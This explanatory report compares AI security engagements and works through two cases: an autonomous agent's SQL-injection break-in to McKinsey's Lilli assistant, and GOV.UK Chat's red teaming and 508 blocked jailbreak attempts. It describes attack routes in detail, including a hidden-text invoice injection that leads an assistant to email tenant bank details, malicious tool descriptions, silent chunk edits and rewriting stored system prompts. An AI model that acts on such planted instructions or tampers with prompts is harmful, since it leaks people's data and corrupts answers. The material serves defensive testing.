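# Combining AI Security Reviews, Red Teams, Retrieval Tests and Process Audits

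## The systems and the four kinds of engagement

An AI security assessment examines whether someone could make an AI system disclose, alter or destroy something it should not. Most organisations that commission one rent a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, and build a product around it, such as a search page for company documents or an assistant that handles email. The supplier runs the model and its servers. According to the *AI Security Overview*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), the customer remains responsible for the application, the prompts, the documents, the users' identities, the permissions of any tools, and the monitoring. A good result for the model therefore does not show that the product is secure.

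An organisation can check its own part through an engagement, which is a piece of security work that an internal or external team carries out with an agreed scope, method, period and report. Engagements on AI systems fall roughly into four kinds: exposure reviews, focused red teams, retrieval-specific tests and process audits. What each kind can find depends on how document assistants and agents work.

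### How a document assistant answers a question

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for each question and a language model answers from them. A hypothetical lettings agency with forty staff might use RAG for an assistant that answers their questions about tenancies, repairs and office rules. The model was not trained on the agency's files, so when a clerk asks who pays for the boiler at a certain flat, the software finds the relevant passages of the lease and gives them to the model with the question.

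Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Connectors collect files from the shared drive, the repairs inbox and a web form where contractors upload invoices (ingestion). The software then splits each file into passages called chunks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that chunk size is a compromise, because a large chunk can bury its main idea and a small one can cut a thought in half. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A vector database stores the result (indexing).

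When a question arrives, the software converts it into a vector in the same way and fetches the few chunks whose vectors are closest to it (retrieval). Often another model, called a reranker, then ranks these chunks more precisely. The software combines the chosen chunks, the question and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) into one text, and the language model uses that text to write its answer (generation).

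OWASP divides this pipeline into five stages and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) divides it into six, but the difference matters little for testing. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) argues that each stage may be a separate attack surface, a place where an outsider can get at the system. A tester who only types questions into the chat window interacts directly with very little of the pipeline.

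Untrusted text enters a RAG system through the user's question and through retrieved documents. OWASP describes retrieval as "a second, mostly invisible input channel", because the user sees only the question while the model also receives whatever the retriever picked. A contractor with no account on the agency's assistant can still get text to the model by uploading an invoice.

The index can also leak data when nobody intends harm. Only managers can open the personnel folder on the agency's shared drive, but the vector database holds its own copies of the chunks, and such databases rarely enforce the original store's per-document permissions. Deleting a file from the drive does not by itself delete its chunks from the database. Someone who obtains the stored vectors can also try to reconstruct the text from them without querying the model.

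The particular danger in untrusted text is prompt injection, in which a model treats the text as an instruction against its operator's wishes. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or the result of a tool. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Current language models, however, "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). OWASP therefore advises operators to assume that some injections will get past every filter, and to limit the damage they can do.

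### How an agent acts

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a browser, email or code. It typically works in a loop. The model reads the task and a list of available tools, then writes a request to use one of them, for instance to search an inbox. Ordinary software executes the request and adds the result to the prompt. The model reads the result and picks the next action, until the task is complete. OWASP treats "agentic" as a matter of degree, from a mildly agentic camera that opens a door to a system that plans and acts in a loop without human intervention.

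Suppose the lettings agency gives its assistant an email tool so that it can send a contractor the details of a repair. The assistant is now both a RAG system and an agent, and every tool result is another route by which untrusted text can reach the model. NIST, the US standards agency, calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. The model also reads the descriptions of its tools. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool comes with a plain-language description. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that a malicious description can steer the model. Notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions can also contain untrusted text.

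An attacker can make an agent leak data only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model has access to sensitive data, and there is a way to send data out. OWASP, crediting the programmer Simon Willison, calls this combination the lethal trifecta. At the agency, the email tool can send data out. A RAG assistant with no tools may also meet all three conditions, because a link in an answer can carry data to an outside address.

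The older kinds of fault still matter. A NIST request for information in the Federal Register (2026) separates the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in authentication or memory management, from those that come from the embedded model. This distinction is useful for organising research, but an attacker will use a forgotten password if that is easier than writing a document to manipulate the model.

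### The four engagements

None of the four names has a standard definition, so each needs one.

An exposure review is a broad engagement that lists a system's components, interfaces, data and permissions and checks each for known or evident weaknesses. The closest practice in ordinary security is vulnerability management, which according to NCSC's *Vulnerability scanning tools and services* typically starts by discovering and classifying an organisation's assets and then detects and ranks their weaknesses. UK Government Security recommends automated scanning for known vulnerabilities as cost-effective and scalable. Scanning is somewhat harder for AI products because established databases have few entries for software this new. Version names can also be a problem. Yang and colleagues give the example of a popular model server whose versions have names like "b7824", which don't work with the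 usual comparison of version numbers.

In a focused red team, testers pursue a chosen harmful outcome as an attacker would, chaining weaknesses where they can. The outcome might be the theft of customer records or an unapproved payment. For agents, OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends pursuing such a goal across several sessions and attack paths, because a safeguard that holds on the first turn of a conversation may fail by the tenth. Testers also target the staff who approve the agent's actions, and may try to wear them down with false urgency or a flood of requests.

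A retrieval-specific test examines whether a system fetches documents the user is not allowed to see, or lets planted documents change its answers. If the retriever returns a forbidden passage, OWASP counts the test as failed even if the model does not use it, because the data has already crossed the access boundary. Testers therefore query the index directly as well as through the chat window.

A process audit examines whether an organisation has the procedures it is meant to have, follows them and can document them. In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a Google white paper, Grzelak, Olive and Pande (2025) compare security assurance to quality assurance in a factory, where inspectors examine both the finished goods and the process that made them. A process audit corresponds to the inspection of the process. It matters most in a regulated deployment, where the operator must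 show a supervisor or certifier that the AI system is secure.

| Engagement | Question to answer | Access the team needs | Form of a typical finding | What a clean report does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure review | What can outsiders and users reach, and does any of it have a known or evident weakness? | Inventory, network addresses, configuration, permission lists; source code where available | A named component with a named weakness, a severity and a fix | That no unknown flaw exists, or that sound-looking parts cannot combine into an attack |
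| Focused red team | Can an attacker with given means bring about this particular harm? | Whatever the supposed attacker would have, often an ordinary account and a way to plant text; the production configuration | A route to the harm, step by step, with the share of attempts that worked | That other harms are out of reach, or that a team with more time would fail |
| Retrieval-specific test | Do users receive passages they may not see, and can a planted document change an answer? | Accounts with different rights, direct queries to the index, a way to add documents | A passage that reached the wrong account, or a planted text that altered answers | That other document sources are safe, or that the tools and the web application are |
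| Process audit | Does the organisation have, follow and document its procedures? | Policies, logs, approval records, interviews with staff | A rule, and the occasions on which staff did not follow it | That the procedures would stop an attack if everyone followed them |

The right-hand column applies only to what the team examined. OWASP asks testers to agree on minimum coverage in advance, list what they left out, and report any untested ingestion path as a finding rather than assume it is safe.

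### Penetration tests, threat models and loose names

A penetration test, which many buyers will already know, is a time-limited attempt to exploit technical weaknesses in a defined system. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, which describes the scheme for testing British public-sector and critical systems, stresses that testers use the tools and techniques an adversary might. Among the four engagements, the test falls between the exposure review and the focused red team. Testers try to exploit weaknesses that a reviewer would only list, but they work through a defined system rather than pursue one particular harm. The test's purpose also overlaps with the audit's. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* reproduces NCSC guidance that likens the test to an external financial audit. On that view, a penetration test provides assurance about an organisation's own process for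 finding and managing vulnerabilities, and should not be its main way of finding them.

A threat model is a written account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, and where trusted and untrusted parts meet. It is not itself an engagement, but the technical engagements all depend on it. *AI red teaming design*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a bank that hires a team to break into its vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears someone who would talk an employee into opening the door. A team with the wrong equipment may fail to get in and leave the bank with a false sense of security.

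The same applies to software for testing AI. In one of CSET's threat models, an office assistant reads and sends email, and an attacker hides instructions in a message to obtain company data. A tool built for that case is a poor guide to whether the same assistant might destroy files while serving an honest user, because the people involved, the harm and the consequences all differ.

Sellers do not keep these distinctions, so a buyer learns more from an engagement's statement of scope than from its title. Sellers use "AI red teaming" for everything from consulting projects to automated platforms. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules). OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation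 Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is largely meant to help them tell the difference. Specialists are not much more consistent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the practice's scope, structure or assessment criteria, and a tendency to test the model while neglecting the product around it. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) includes infrastructure assessment in red teaming, though that work mostly belongs in an exposure review. The meaning of "penetration test" has also begun to widen. OWASP uses the term for conventional testing at the start of its testing guide, and later for tests that include prompt injection.

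### What counts as evidence

A more reliable way to tell engagements apart is by the kind of proof they deliver. Yang and colleagues, whose June 2026 report for Tencent Zhuque Lab describes an open-source testing tool called AI-Infra-Guard, sort security findings into four classes according to the evidence that establishes them:

- Signature evidence is a known pattern that an outside observer can see, such as a version number with a published flaw or a configuration file that anyone can download.
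- Semantic evidence comes from working out what code or text means. A reviewer may find a hidden instruction in a tool's description, or code that does something the description omits.
- Behavioural evidence appears only when someone interacts with the running system, for example when an agent reveals its system prompt under questioning.
- Statistical evidence comes from many attempts taken together. How well a model resists jailbreaks is the standard case.

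From this they conclude that an assessment method is valid only if it yields enough evidence to establish the property in question. A scanner can show that an old version is running but not whether the agent reveals its instructions. Reading source code does not establish how a hosted agent will respond, and testing one hostile prompt gives little evidence of resistance to the thousands of ways to rephrase it. More effort with the wrong method does not help. They also hold that each part of the system should be tested with the least expensive method that can still produce the evidence needed. Paying for a language model to look for a publicly exposed server, for example, gains nothing over a simple pattern match and is slower and less repeatable.

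The principle is close to true by definition, and the rule is sensible. Assigning one class to each layer of a system deserves more caution, because the assignment matches the modules of Tencent's own tool one for one and the argument for it rests on examples. Even in that tool, the boundaries between classes are unclear. Of its 1,443 vulnerability rules, 87 contain no version condition and apply whenever the scanner recognises the product. The scanner also reports a possible flaw when it cannot read the version. These findings look like signature evidence, but they are inferences that someone still has to confirm. Behavioural evidence can be very strong. In one of the tool's tests, the attacker asks the agent to fetch a web page containing a secret token, and the attack counts as a success only if the agent's reply includes the token.

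Statistical evidence is the easiest to misread. Its usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their stated goal. If testers make *n* attempts and a judge marks each reply 1 for success or 0 for failure, the rate is the sum of the marks divided by *n*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack drawn from the population described in the threat model would succeed by the true criterion. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities and each does so accurately. In the paper's example, one jailbreaking method scores 65% and another 40% on the same system. These scores describe the results for the particular prompts, settings and judge used, but they do not by themselves show that the first method is better.

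How testers count attempts can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose an injection works 2% of the time and each try is independent. An attacker who tries a hundred times has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once, so one tester could accurately report 2% and another 87%. Small samples can also hide failures. A defence that fails on average once in twenty attempts will still survive thirty in a row about 21% of the time. OWASP therefore asks for rates instead of the single pass or fail of a conventional report, yet *AVISE* (2026) cites research that found most testing frameworks for language models treat each run as an isolated event. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that a rate is specific to its test session and may not be reproducible, and that a banking chatbot's score means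 little unless the attacks are about banking.

The four engagements map onto these classes with some overlap. An exposure review yields mainly signature evidence, but also semantic evidence when the reviewers read code, configuration or tool descriptions. A retrieval-specific test yields behavioural evidence, which becomes statistical when testers measure how often planted documents influence the answers. A focused red team also yields behavioural evidence, and can produce statistics if it repeats an attack often enough. If the team stops at the first success, often because of cost, it shows that an attack route exists but not how reliably it works.

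Process audits do not fit the scheme of Yang and colleagues, which covers only software and has no class for approvals, tickets, logs and staff testimony. These records make a fifth class. Under the sufficiency principle, they are indispensable for questions such as who approved last month's change, which no scan of a running system can establish, but useless for questions such as how the model will answer a hostile document.

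The cheapest-sufficient rule also applies only when someone has named the property to check. An organisation can name "no database open to the internet" in advance and check it cheaply, but it can seldom list every combination of harmless features that together allow a theft. It might pay for a red team to look for those combinations.

### One assistant, four faults

Suppose the lettings agency's assistant has four faults on the same day.

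The assistant's vector database has an administration page that anyone on the internet can open without a password. An exposure review finds this quickly by recognising the product and requesting the page from outside. People who test the assistant by talking to it could miss this for weeks, because nothing in its answers is wrong.

The index includes the personnel folder but not the folder's permissions, so a clerk who asks how the agency arranges cover for parental leave receives a paragraph from a colleague's private letter. An exposure reviewer who compares the permission lists of the drive and the index might suspect this problem. Confirming it requires a retrieval-specific test, in which the tester signs in as a clerk and asks for information that only managers may read.

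A contractor uploads an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to include the tenant's bank details in its next repair summary. Later, a manager asks the assistant to send the contractor a summary, and the assistant includes the bank details. Each component worked as intended: the form accepts invoices from contractors, the retriever fetches documents about the repair, the manager is allowed to see bank details, and the email tool is allowed to write to contractors. A retrieval-specific test could show that the hidden instruction reaches the model and changes an answer. A focused red team aimed at stealing bank details would test the whole attack, including whether the email tool sends the details to the contractor.

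Finally, the agency's rules require a second person to approve every change to the system prompt. The log lists eleven changes since March, but only two were approved. The current wording happens to be sound, so the technical tests find nothing wrong with it. A process audit compares the log with the rule and reports nine breaches. One of the nine unapproved versions may have exposed a tenant's data while it was live, but nobody can test that now unless the agency kept the old wording and the conversations.

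## McKinsey's Lilli: a web flaw beneath a document assistant

The lettings agency's unprotected database page closely resembles a real case. McKinsey & Company, the management consultancy, runs a document assistant called Lilli for its staff of more than 40,000, who use it to search the firm's past research, analyse documents and plan client work. CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, reported in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* on 9 March 2026 that its automated agent had gained full access to Lilli's live database within two hours.

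Lilli is a RAG system. In early 2025, McKinsey's then technology chief told The Stack, a technology news site, that it combined keyword and vector search, reranked the results, filtered them for relevance and cited its source documents. CodeWall's agent got in without manipulating any of these parts or the language model.

### The way in

The agent started with a domain name and no account. It found public documentation for Lilli's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the system. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses that receive these requests, and 22 of them accepted requests without authentication, that is, without checking who sent them.

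One of the 22 endpoints wrote users' search queries to the database. Requests reached it in JSON, a format that pairs field names with values, such as "city" with "Leeds". Lilli's software protected the values against SQL injection in the standard way, by sending them to the database separately from the command. But it pasted the field names directly into the command, so anyone who altered a field name could change what the database did. The database's error messages repeated the altered names, which revealed the flaw. The agent made fifteen more attempts, using those messages to work out the structure of the command, until live data came back. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the break-in cost $20 in model usage.

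The agent also found that the application returned an employee's search history without checking that the caller was allowed to see it. This flaw, called broken object-level authorisation, is about as well known as SQL injection.

D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, concludes that this was an ordinary application-security incident that reached an AI system. D'Angelo co-founded Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI, so he had no obvious reason to play down the AI side. He also considers the flaw plausible, because the standard protection for values does not cover the names of tables and columns. Programmers have to restrict those names another way, usually by accepting only the ones on a fixed list.

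### What was reachable and what the agent read

CodeWall reports that the database held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also reports access to 3.68 million document chunks and 95 sets of system prompts and model settings. It says the injection allowed writing as well as reading.

McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and told The Stack that it had "fixed the issue within hours". It said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information. According to CodeWall's timeline, the agent found the flaw on 28 February and CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. By the end of 2 March, McKinsey had closed the open endpoints, blocked the public documentation and taken a development environment offline. But a person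 close to McKinsey dated the alert to the end of February, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

The two companies' statements can both be true because they mostly describe different things. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, distinguishes between what an intruder could have reached, what the intruder accessed, and what investigators can verify the intruder copied out. CodeWall's large numbers describe what its agent could have reached. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and Kiledjian notes that the agent may have inferred some totals from the database's row counts without retrieving the records.

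If CodeWall's account is accurate, some access took place. CodeWall says that live data came back, including an employee identifier, and that its agent read individual search histories. It does not claim to have copied the whole database or changed a prompt, and it says it kept access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw. McKinsey's statement covers only client information, not employees' accounts or their internal messages. A finding of "no evidence" also depends on how good the logs were, which McKinsey has not described publicly.

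Accounts differ on whether the files themselves were exposed. The Financial Times reports that CodeWall obtained a list of 728,000 file names. According to the newspaper's unnamed source, McKinsey stored the documents elsewhere and they were "never at risk". However, CodeWall's post mentions direct download addresses as well as names. Nothing published shows whether those addresses worked for an outsider.

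Later accounts make claims that go further than CodeWall's. CodeWall counted 95 configurations across 12 types of model, but Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) and other accounts describe 95 writable system prompts. Milliman, a consultancy, describes the agent "pulling out" all 46.5 million messages and the credentials of 57,000 users, though CodeWall reported user accounts, not credentials.

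CodeWall also stood to gain from a dramatic story. Its post ends by inviting organisations to try its product, and Price told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. On the forum Hacker News, CodeWall's founder wrote that a language model had produced most of the post's factual content from the agent's findings. The core of the report is still credible, mainly because McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability and fixed it, but the exact totals come only from CodeWall.

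### Whether McKinsey had authorised the test

CodeWall says its agent suggested McKinsey as a target partly because the firm had a public policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The policy is on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with outside security researchers. Price told The Stack that in his view the policy "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". He also said that McKinsey's staff had read and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date.

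DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) places the hack within McKinsey's disclosure programme, which it describes as an invitation to probe "designated" systems. But it does not show that Lilli's live database was one of them, and Kiledjian found no confirmation that it was. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for card payments, notes that disclosure policies often do not authorise testing, whereas bug bounties (programmes that pay for reported flaws) authorise tests of specific assets. NCC Group's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, expressly does not invite researchers to scan the company's systems.

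CodeWall's work was therefore not an engagement in the sense used here, since nobody has shown that McKinsey agreed to a scope, method or period. It is useful evidence of what an outsider could find, but weaker evidence of how a commissioned test would have gone, because a client might have kept the testers away from the live database or told them to stop at the first open endpoint.

### From the database to the answers

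Lilli's database held the assistant's system prompts as well as ordinary records, so an attacker who could write to it could have changed how the assistant behaved without releasing any new software. CodeWall suggests an attacker could have skewed financial advice, removed the assistant's safety rules, or told it to put confidential information into answers that consultants might then paste into client documents.

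Editing the system prompt controls the model more reliably than prompt injection does, because the model is already meant to follow that prompt. One edit would also affect everyone whose conversations used it.

An attacker with write access to the indexed documents could make a less noticeable change by editing the text of a chunk and leaving its vector alone. The retriever would keep fetching the chunk for the same questions, and the answer would still cite a genuine McKinsey document. A planted document would have to rank high enough against the genuine ones to be retrieved. Consultants would notice the edit only if they opened the original and compared it with the answer. It is less clear that an attacker could have edited Lilli's chunks than its prompts. CodeWall claims write access to the entire production database, but its description of the chunks mentions only reading them.

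CodeWall also claims that an altered prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, since a company may log database changes or keep earlier versions of its prompts. Wharton recommends version histories and integrity checks, and suggests that organisations ask after a breach whether anyone changed the model's behaviour. McKinsey's published statement does not address that question.

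### What each engagement would probably have found

McKinsey has not published the tests that Lilli went through, so any answer here is a judgement based on CodeWall's description.

An exposure review would probably have found the public documentation and the 22 open endpoints. The reviewer needs only a list of the endpoints and can then try calling each one without logging in. Requiring a login for those endpoints would have kept outsiders away from the injection flaw even if nobody had noticed it, though any employee with an account might still have been able to exploit it. Finding the injection flaw takes more work, because someone has to read the code or send altered field names. D'Angelo recommends looking for this flaw, for routes that bypass authentication, and for prompts stored as ordinary editable data.

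A focused red team's chances of finding the flaw would have depended heavily on its scope. If McKinsey had given testers an ordinary account and asked them to attack Lilli through the chat window, whatever they typed would normally have reached the server as values in fields that the chat page had already named. The software handled those values safely. The testers could have spent weeks on jailbreaks without sending a single request to the vulnerable endpoint. They might then have reported accurately that Lilli had resisted their attacks, but that finding would have been of little use to McKinsey.

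The same testers might have done much better if McKinsey had asked them to change Lilli's advice by any means. They would then have had a reason to find out where the prompts were stored and which parts of the system could reach them.

A retrieval test might have found part of the problem. Testers who queried the index directly, with different accounts and with no account, could have discovered that the document chunks were exposed. They might also have noticed the leaking search histories, but only if they treated them as data to protect, since search histories are not documents in the index. Uploading hostile documents would not have revealed the database flaw.

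McKinsey's *Information Security Program Overview* (2025), dated a year before the incident, gives some evidence of what a process auditor would have seen. It sets out a policy of denying any access not explicitly granted and requires multi-factor authentication for applications that host confidential data. It also describes code reviews, penetration tests before launch and periodically afterwards, regular vulnerability scans and a yearly assessment by an independent third party.

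That is a respectable programme on paper. An auditor could have passed it after checking only that the policies and test reports existed. Picking some of Lilli's live endpoints and asking who had approved leaving them without a login might have revealed that the system did not follow the rule. The overview covers the whole firm and does not mention Lilli, so it does not show which of these checks Lilli received.

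### Why the scanners missed it

Although the flaw was of an old type, an ordinary vulnerability scan would probably not have found it. CodeWall reports that McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing in the more than two years that Lilli had been running, and Price told The Stack that outside penetration tests had missed the flaw too. CodeWall then tried ZAP, a widely used open-source web scanner, which also failed to find it.

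These claims all come from a company that sells an alternative. CodeWall did not publish its ZAP settings, and it is unclear whether the earlier penetration testers had the vulnerable endpoint in scope. Still, a scanner might well miss this flaw. Lilli was built in-house, so there was no published list of vulnerable versions to compare it with, and signature evidence was of little help. A scanner would have had to trigger the fault by sending unusual requests, and Kiledjian points out that most tools vary the values in a request but not the field names.

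A scanner can detect that an endpoint responds to users who haven't logged in, but it cannot always tell whether the endpoint should. For example, a login page has to respond to them, while a search log does not. Someone who knows the system has to decide, and can do so only for endpoints on the list.

The list can also go out of date. An anonymous Hacker News commenter claiming inside knowledge wrote that Lilli had once been available only through McKinsey's private network and that the firm required an outside penetration test before launch. This is weak evidence, but it would explain how competent testers could have missed the problem. If they tested Lilli while it was internal, their report would have been outdated once the system became reachable from the internet.

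CodeWall's later reports on two other consultancies also point to the inventory. *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reports that the agent found public documentation for 372 endpoints at Boston Consulting Group, including one that ran database commands for anyone who sent them. CodeWall writes that a routine security review should catch such a fault. In *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, the agent got in with a username and password from a file that the website sent to its visitors, and CodeWall concedes that "any scanner could flag it". The agent's reasoning mattered more afterwards, when it combined that login with other weaknesses.

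Three published successes do not show how often such attacks work, because a company that sells attacks has little reason to publicise its failures. A broader survey suggests that simple exposure is common. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports a scan of roughly 3,000 internet-facing copies of one popular AI gateway, a program that passes requests to language models. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe real attackers stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency through exposed AI systems. Cheap automated scanning is the sensible first tool for finding faults like these.

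The quality of an exposure review thus depends on its inventory and the work that follows the scan. Usually a skilled person does that work, noticing an odd error message and investigating it. In Lilli's case a program did it, which suggests that adaptive testing is becoming cheap enough to run often. But an agent that follows up every lead on a live system may read real people's records, a risk that a fixed scan mostly avoids. An organisation that commissions such a test should agree beforehand on where the agent may go and when it must stop. It should also ask for the full list of endpoints, and ask which of them the agent called without logging in and whether it tried altering the field names.

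## GOV.UK Chat: several checks on a public chatbot

Almost all the evidence about GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, comes from the people who built it, whereas most of the evidence about Lilli came from an outsider who broke in. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), designed the chatbot to answer questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas using the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. Since 2023, GDS has checked the chatbot with red teams, staged pilots, a penetration test, formal assessments and live monitoring.

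### How the chatbot works

GOV.UK Chat is a RAG system. The fullest public description is DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record dated 7 October 2025. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. A filter removes whole documents whose type suggests they contain personal data, along with some that would not suit a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000 pages. The software splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, GOV.UK's publishing software automatically sends the new version for indexing.

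Software checks each question for common patterns of personal data, such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. A language model judges whether the user is attempting a jailbreak. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a model also classifies the question, for instance as a greeting, a request for advice or something the guidance could answer, and picks a response from a fixed set.

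If the question is in scope, the retriever finds relevant chunks and a language model writes an answer. In October 2025 that model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which GDS ran in its own account on Amazon's servers. Before the user sees the answer, another model call checks it against a list of rules. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what this check should catch. Each answer comes with links to the pages it is based on.

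The chatbot cannot make decisions or take actions for users. In August 2026 it still answered only from GOV.UK guidance, according to GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

### Red teams and pilots, 2023 to 2025

GDS built the first prototype in July 2023 and tested it in five phases (*The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, GDS, 2024). The first three were internal and included a red team exercise in which colleagues from across government tried to break the system. A dozen users then tried it before GDS invited 1,000 more. The team also removed pages containing personal data and carried out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to people whose data a system handles.

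GDS's lead data scientist, Matthew Gregory, wrote in reply to a reader's comment that the model had been "quite robust" against people trying to break it. The red team had found some exploits, and GDS had added safeguards against them. But expert assessors found that the answers fell short of GOV.UK's standard for accuracy, and the model occasionally invented facts. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

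The most informative published red team result dates from July 2024. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024), which records a design decision, says that red teaming had exposed "a number of problematic scenarios", but does not describe them. The developers did not think they could fix these by rewording the prompt, so they added the check on finished answers. They considered a separate model call for each rule, which would have been more transparent, but chose a single call because it was faster, cheaper and had done well in tests. They accepted that some improper answers might still get through, since the coming pilot was closed to the general public.

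Before a larger web pilot in November 2024, GDS acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that some risk remained and that its own testers had encountered jailbreaks. By then it was working with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a technical team inside government, and the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI), the government's research body for advanced AI.

In January 2025, GDS decided to release the chatbot's source code but keep its prompts private, because jailbreak tests had shown that reading the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage (GDS, *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*, 2025). This is a reasonable precaution, but a red team should still have the prompts. Otherwise its results may not show much about how well the chatbot would resist attacks if the prompts leaked.

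The web pilot attracted 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions. A later pilot in the GOV.UK app gave four weeks' access to 641 people, who asked 2,670 questions. These figures come from GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

### The checks of September 2025 and the public release

GDS completed three more checks in September 2025. Two of them were a further data protection impact assessment and Secure by Design, the government's process for identifying and managing security risks throughout a digital project. These two come closest to a process audit, but they are less independent than an outside auditor's examination because project teams usually do much of the work themselves.

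The third was an IT Health Check (ITHC), the British government's name for a penetration test of a public-sector system. Testers approved under NCSC's CHECK scheme usually carry it out. An ITHC traditionally covers things like servers, logins and web applications, but this one also tested the chatbot's defences against jailbreaks. AISI tested those defences too. DSIT reports that both exercises "highlighted the overall resilience" of the chatbot, but both came with a warning that nobody could guarantee it would resist every attempt.

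On 26 March 2026 GDS opened the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app without publicity, to watch how the safeguards worked in ordinary use. More than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) also mentions safety checks with AISI and other experts before the release but does not date them, so they may be the 2025 tests or later ones. Since the release, automated monitoring has flagged possible safety and quality problems for staff to review.

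### The 508 jailbreak attempts

GDS counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot during the two pilots and reports that its guardrails prevented all of them. Pilot users made these attempts, separately from the red teams' and AISI's work. There was roughly one attempt for every 52 questions, which suggests that operators of any public chatbot should expect them regularly.

If these had been independent attempts on one unchanging system, 508 failures in a row would put the true success rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. However, the system changed between the pilots. GDS designed its 2024 output check around OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) shows that Claude was writing the answers by July 2025. GDS does not say how many of the attempts were made in each pilot.

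It also does not say how it identified jailbreak attempts. If it counted the questions that its jailbreak check had flagged, a perfect score would be unsurprising, because the count might have left out any jailbreak that got past the check. Staff read samples of the conversations, including 1,084 questions and answers from the web pilot, and might have noticed some successful jailbreaks, but they could have missed a rare one.

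The 508 failed attempts are good evidence that casual attempts rarely work, but much weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because few are likely to have come from specialists with hours to spend. Computer Weekly reports that AISI's experts needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak in recent models, up from minutes in earlier ones, though that result concerns models in general rather than GOV.UK Chat.

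### Why this combination suits public documents

Every page in GOV.UK Chat's index is already public, so GDS has little reason to test document permissions. The risk is greater at a company like McKinsey, where a document assistant may leak one client's papers to someone working for another. A jailbreak of GOV.UK Chat would also achieve less, because there are no secret files to steal and no tools to misuse. The attacker might get the chatbot to produce something offensive and post a screenshot, which would embarrass the government.

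Wrong answers are probably the larger danger. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports DSIT's view that up to half the calls to some busy government call centres concern questions the chatbot could handle. People who would once have spoken to an adviser may act on its answer about a tax deadline or a benefit. GDS raised the chatbot's accuracy score from 76% to 90%, using both subject experts and automated evaluation. The standard is strict, and many of the failures are incomplete answers rather than false ones. But about one in ten answers would still fall short, so GDS somewhat understates the risk when it calls it "small" in its design post. A penetration test would not reveal this problem, so GDS needed the evaluations and pilots, although neither is a security engagement.

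Personal data is a concern even on a public website. GDS's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, explains that departments sometimes have legal reasons to publish it. Employment tribunal decisions, for example, name the people involved. A chatbot could make such details much easier to find, or combine facts about someone from several pages. Filtering out whole types of document before indexing is a sensible defence because it does not depend on the model's behaviour, but it can miss names in document types that seemed safe. DSIT refers to an analysis of how well the filter works but does not give the results.

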